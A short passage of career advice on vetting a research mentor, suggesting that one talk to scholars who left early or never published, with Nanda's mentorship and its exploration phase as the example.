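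The scholars a mentor recommends will mostly be the ones who did well, so it is worth talking to one who left early, changed mentors or never published. In Nanda's case, this could be someone who took part in the exploration phase and went no further. Nanda advises against joining a supervisor whose students speak badly of them, even if the supervisor has a great reputation.
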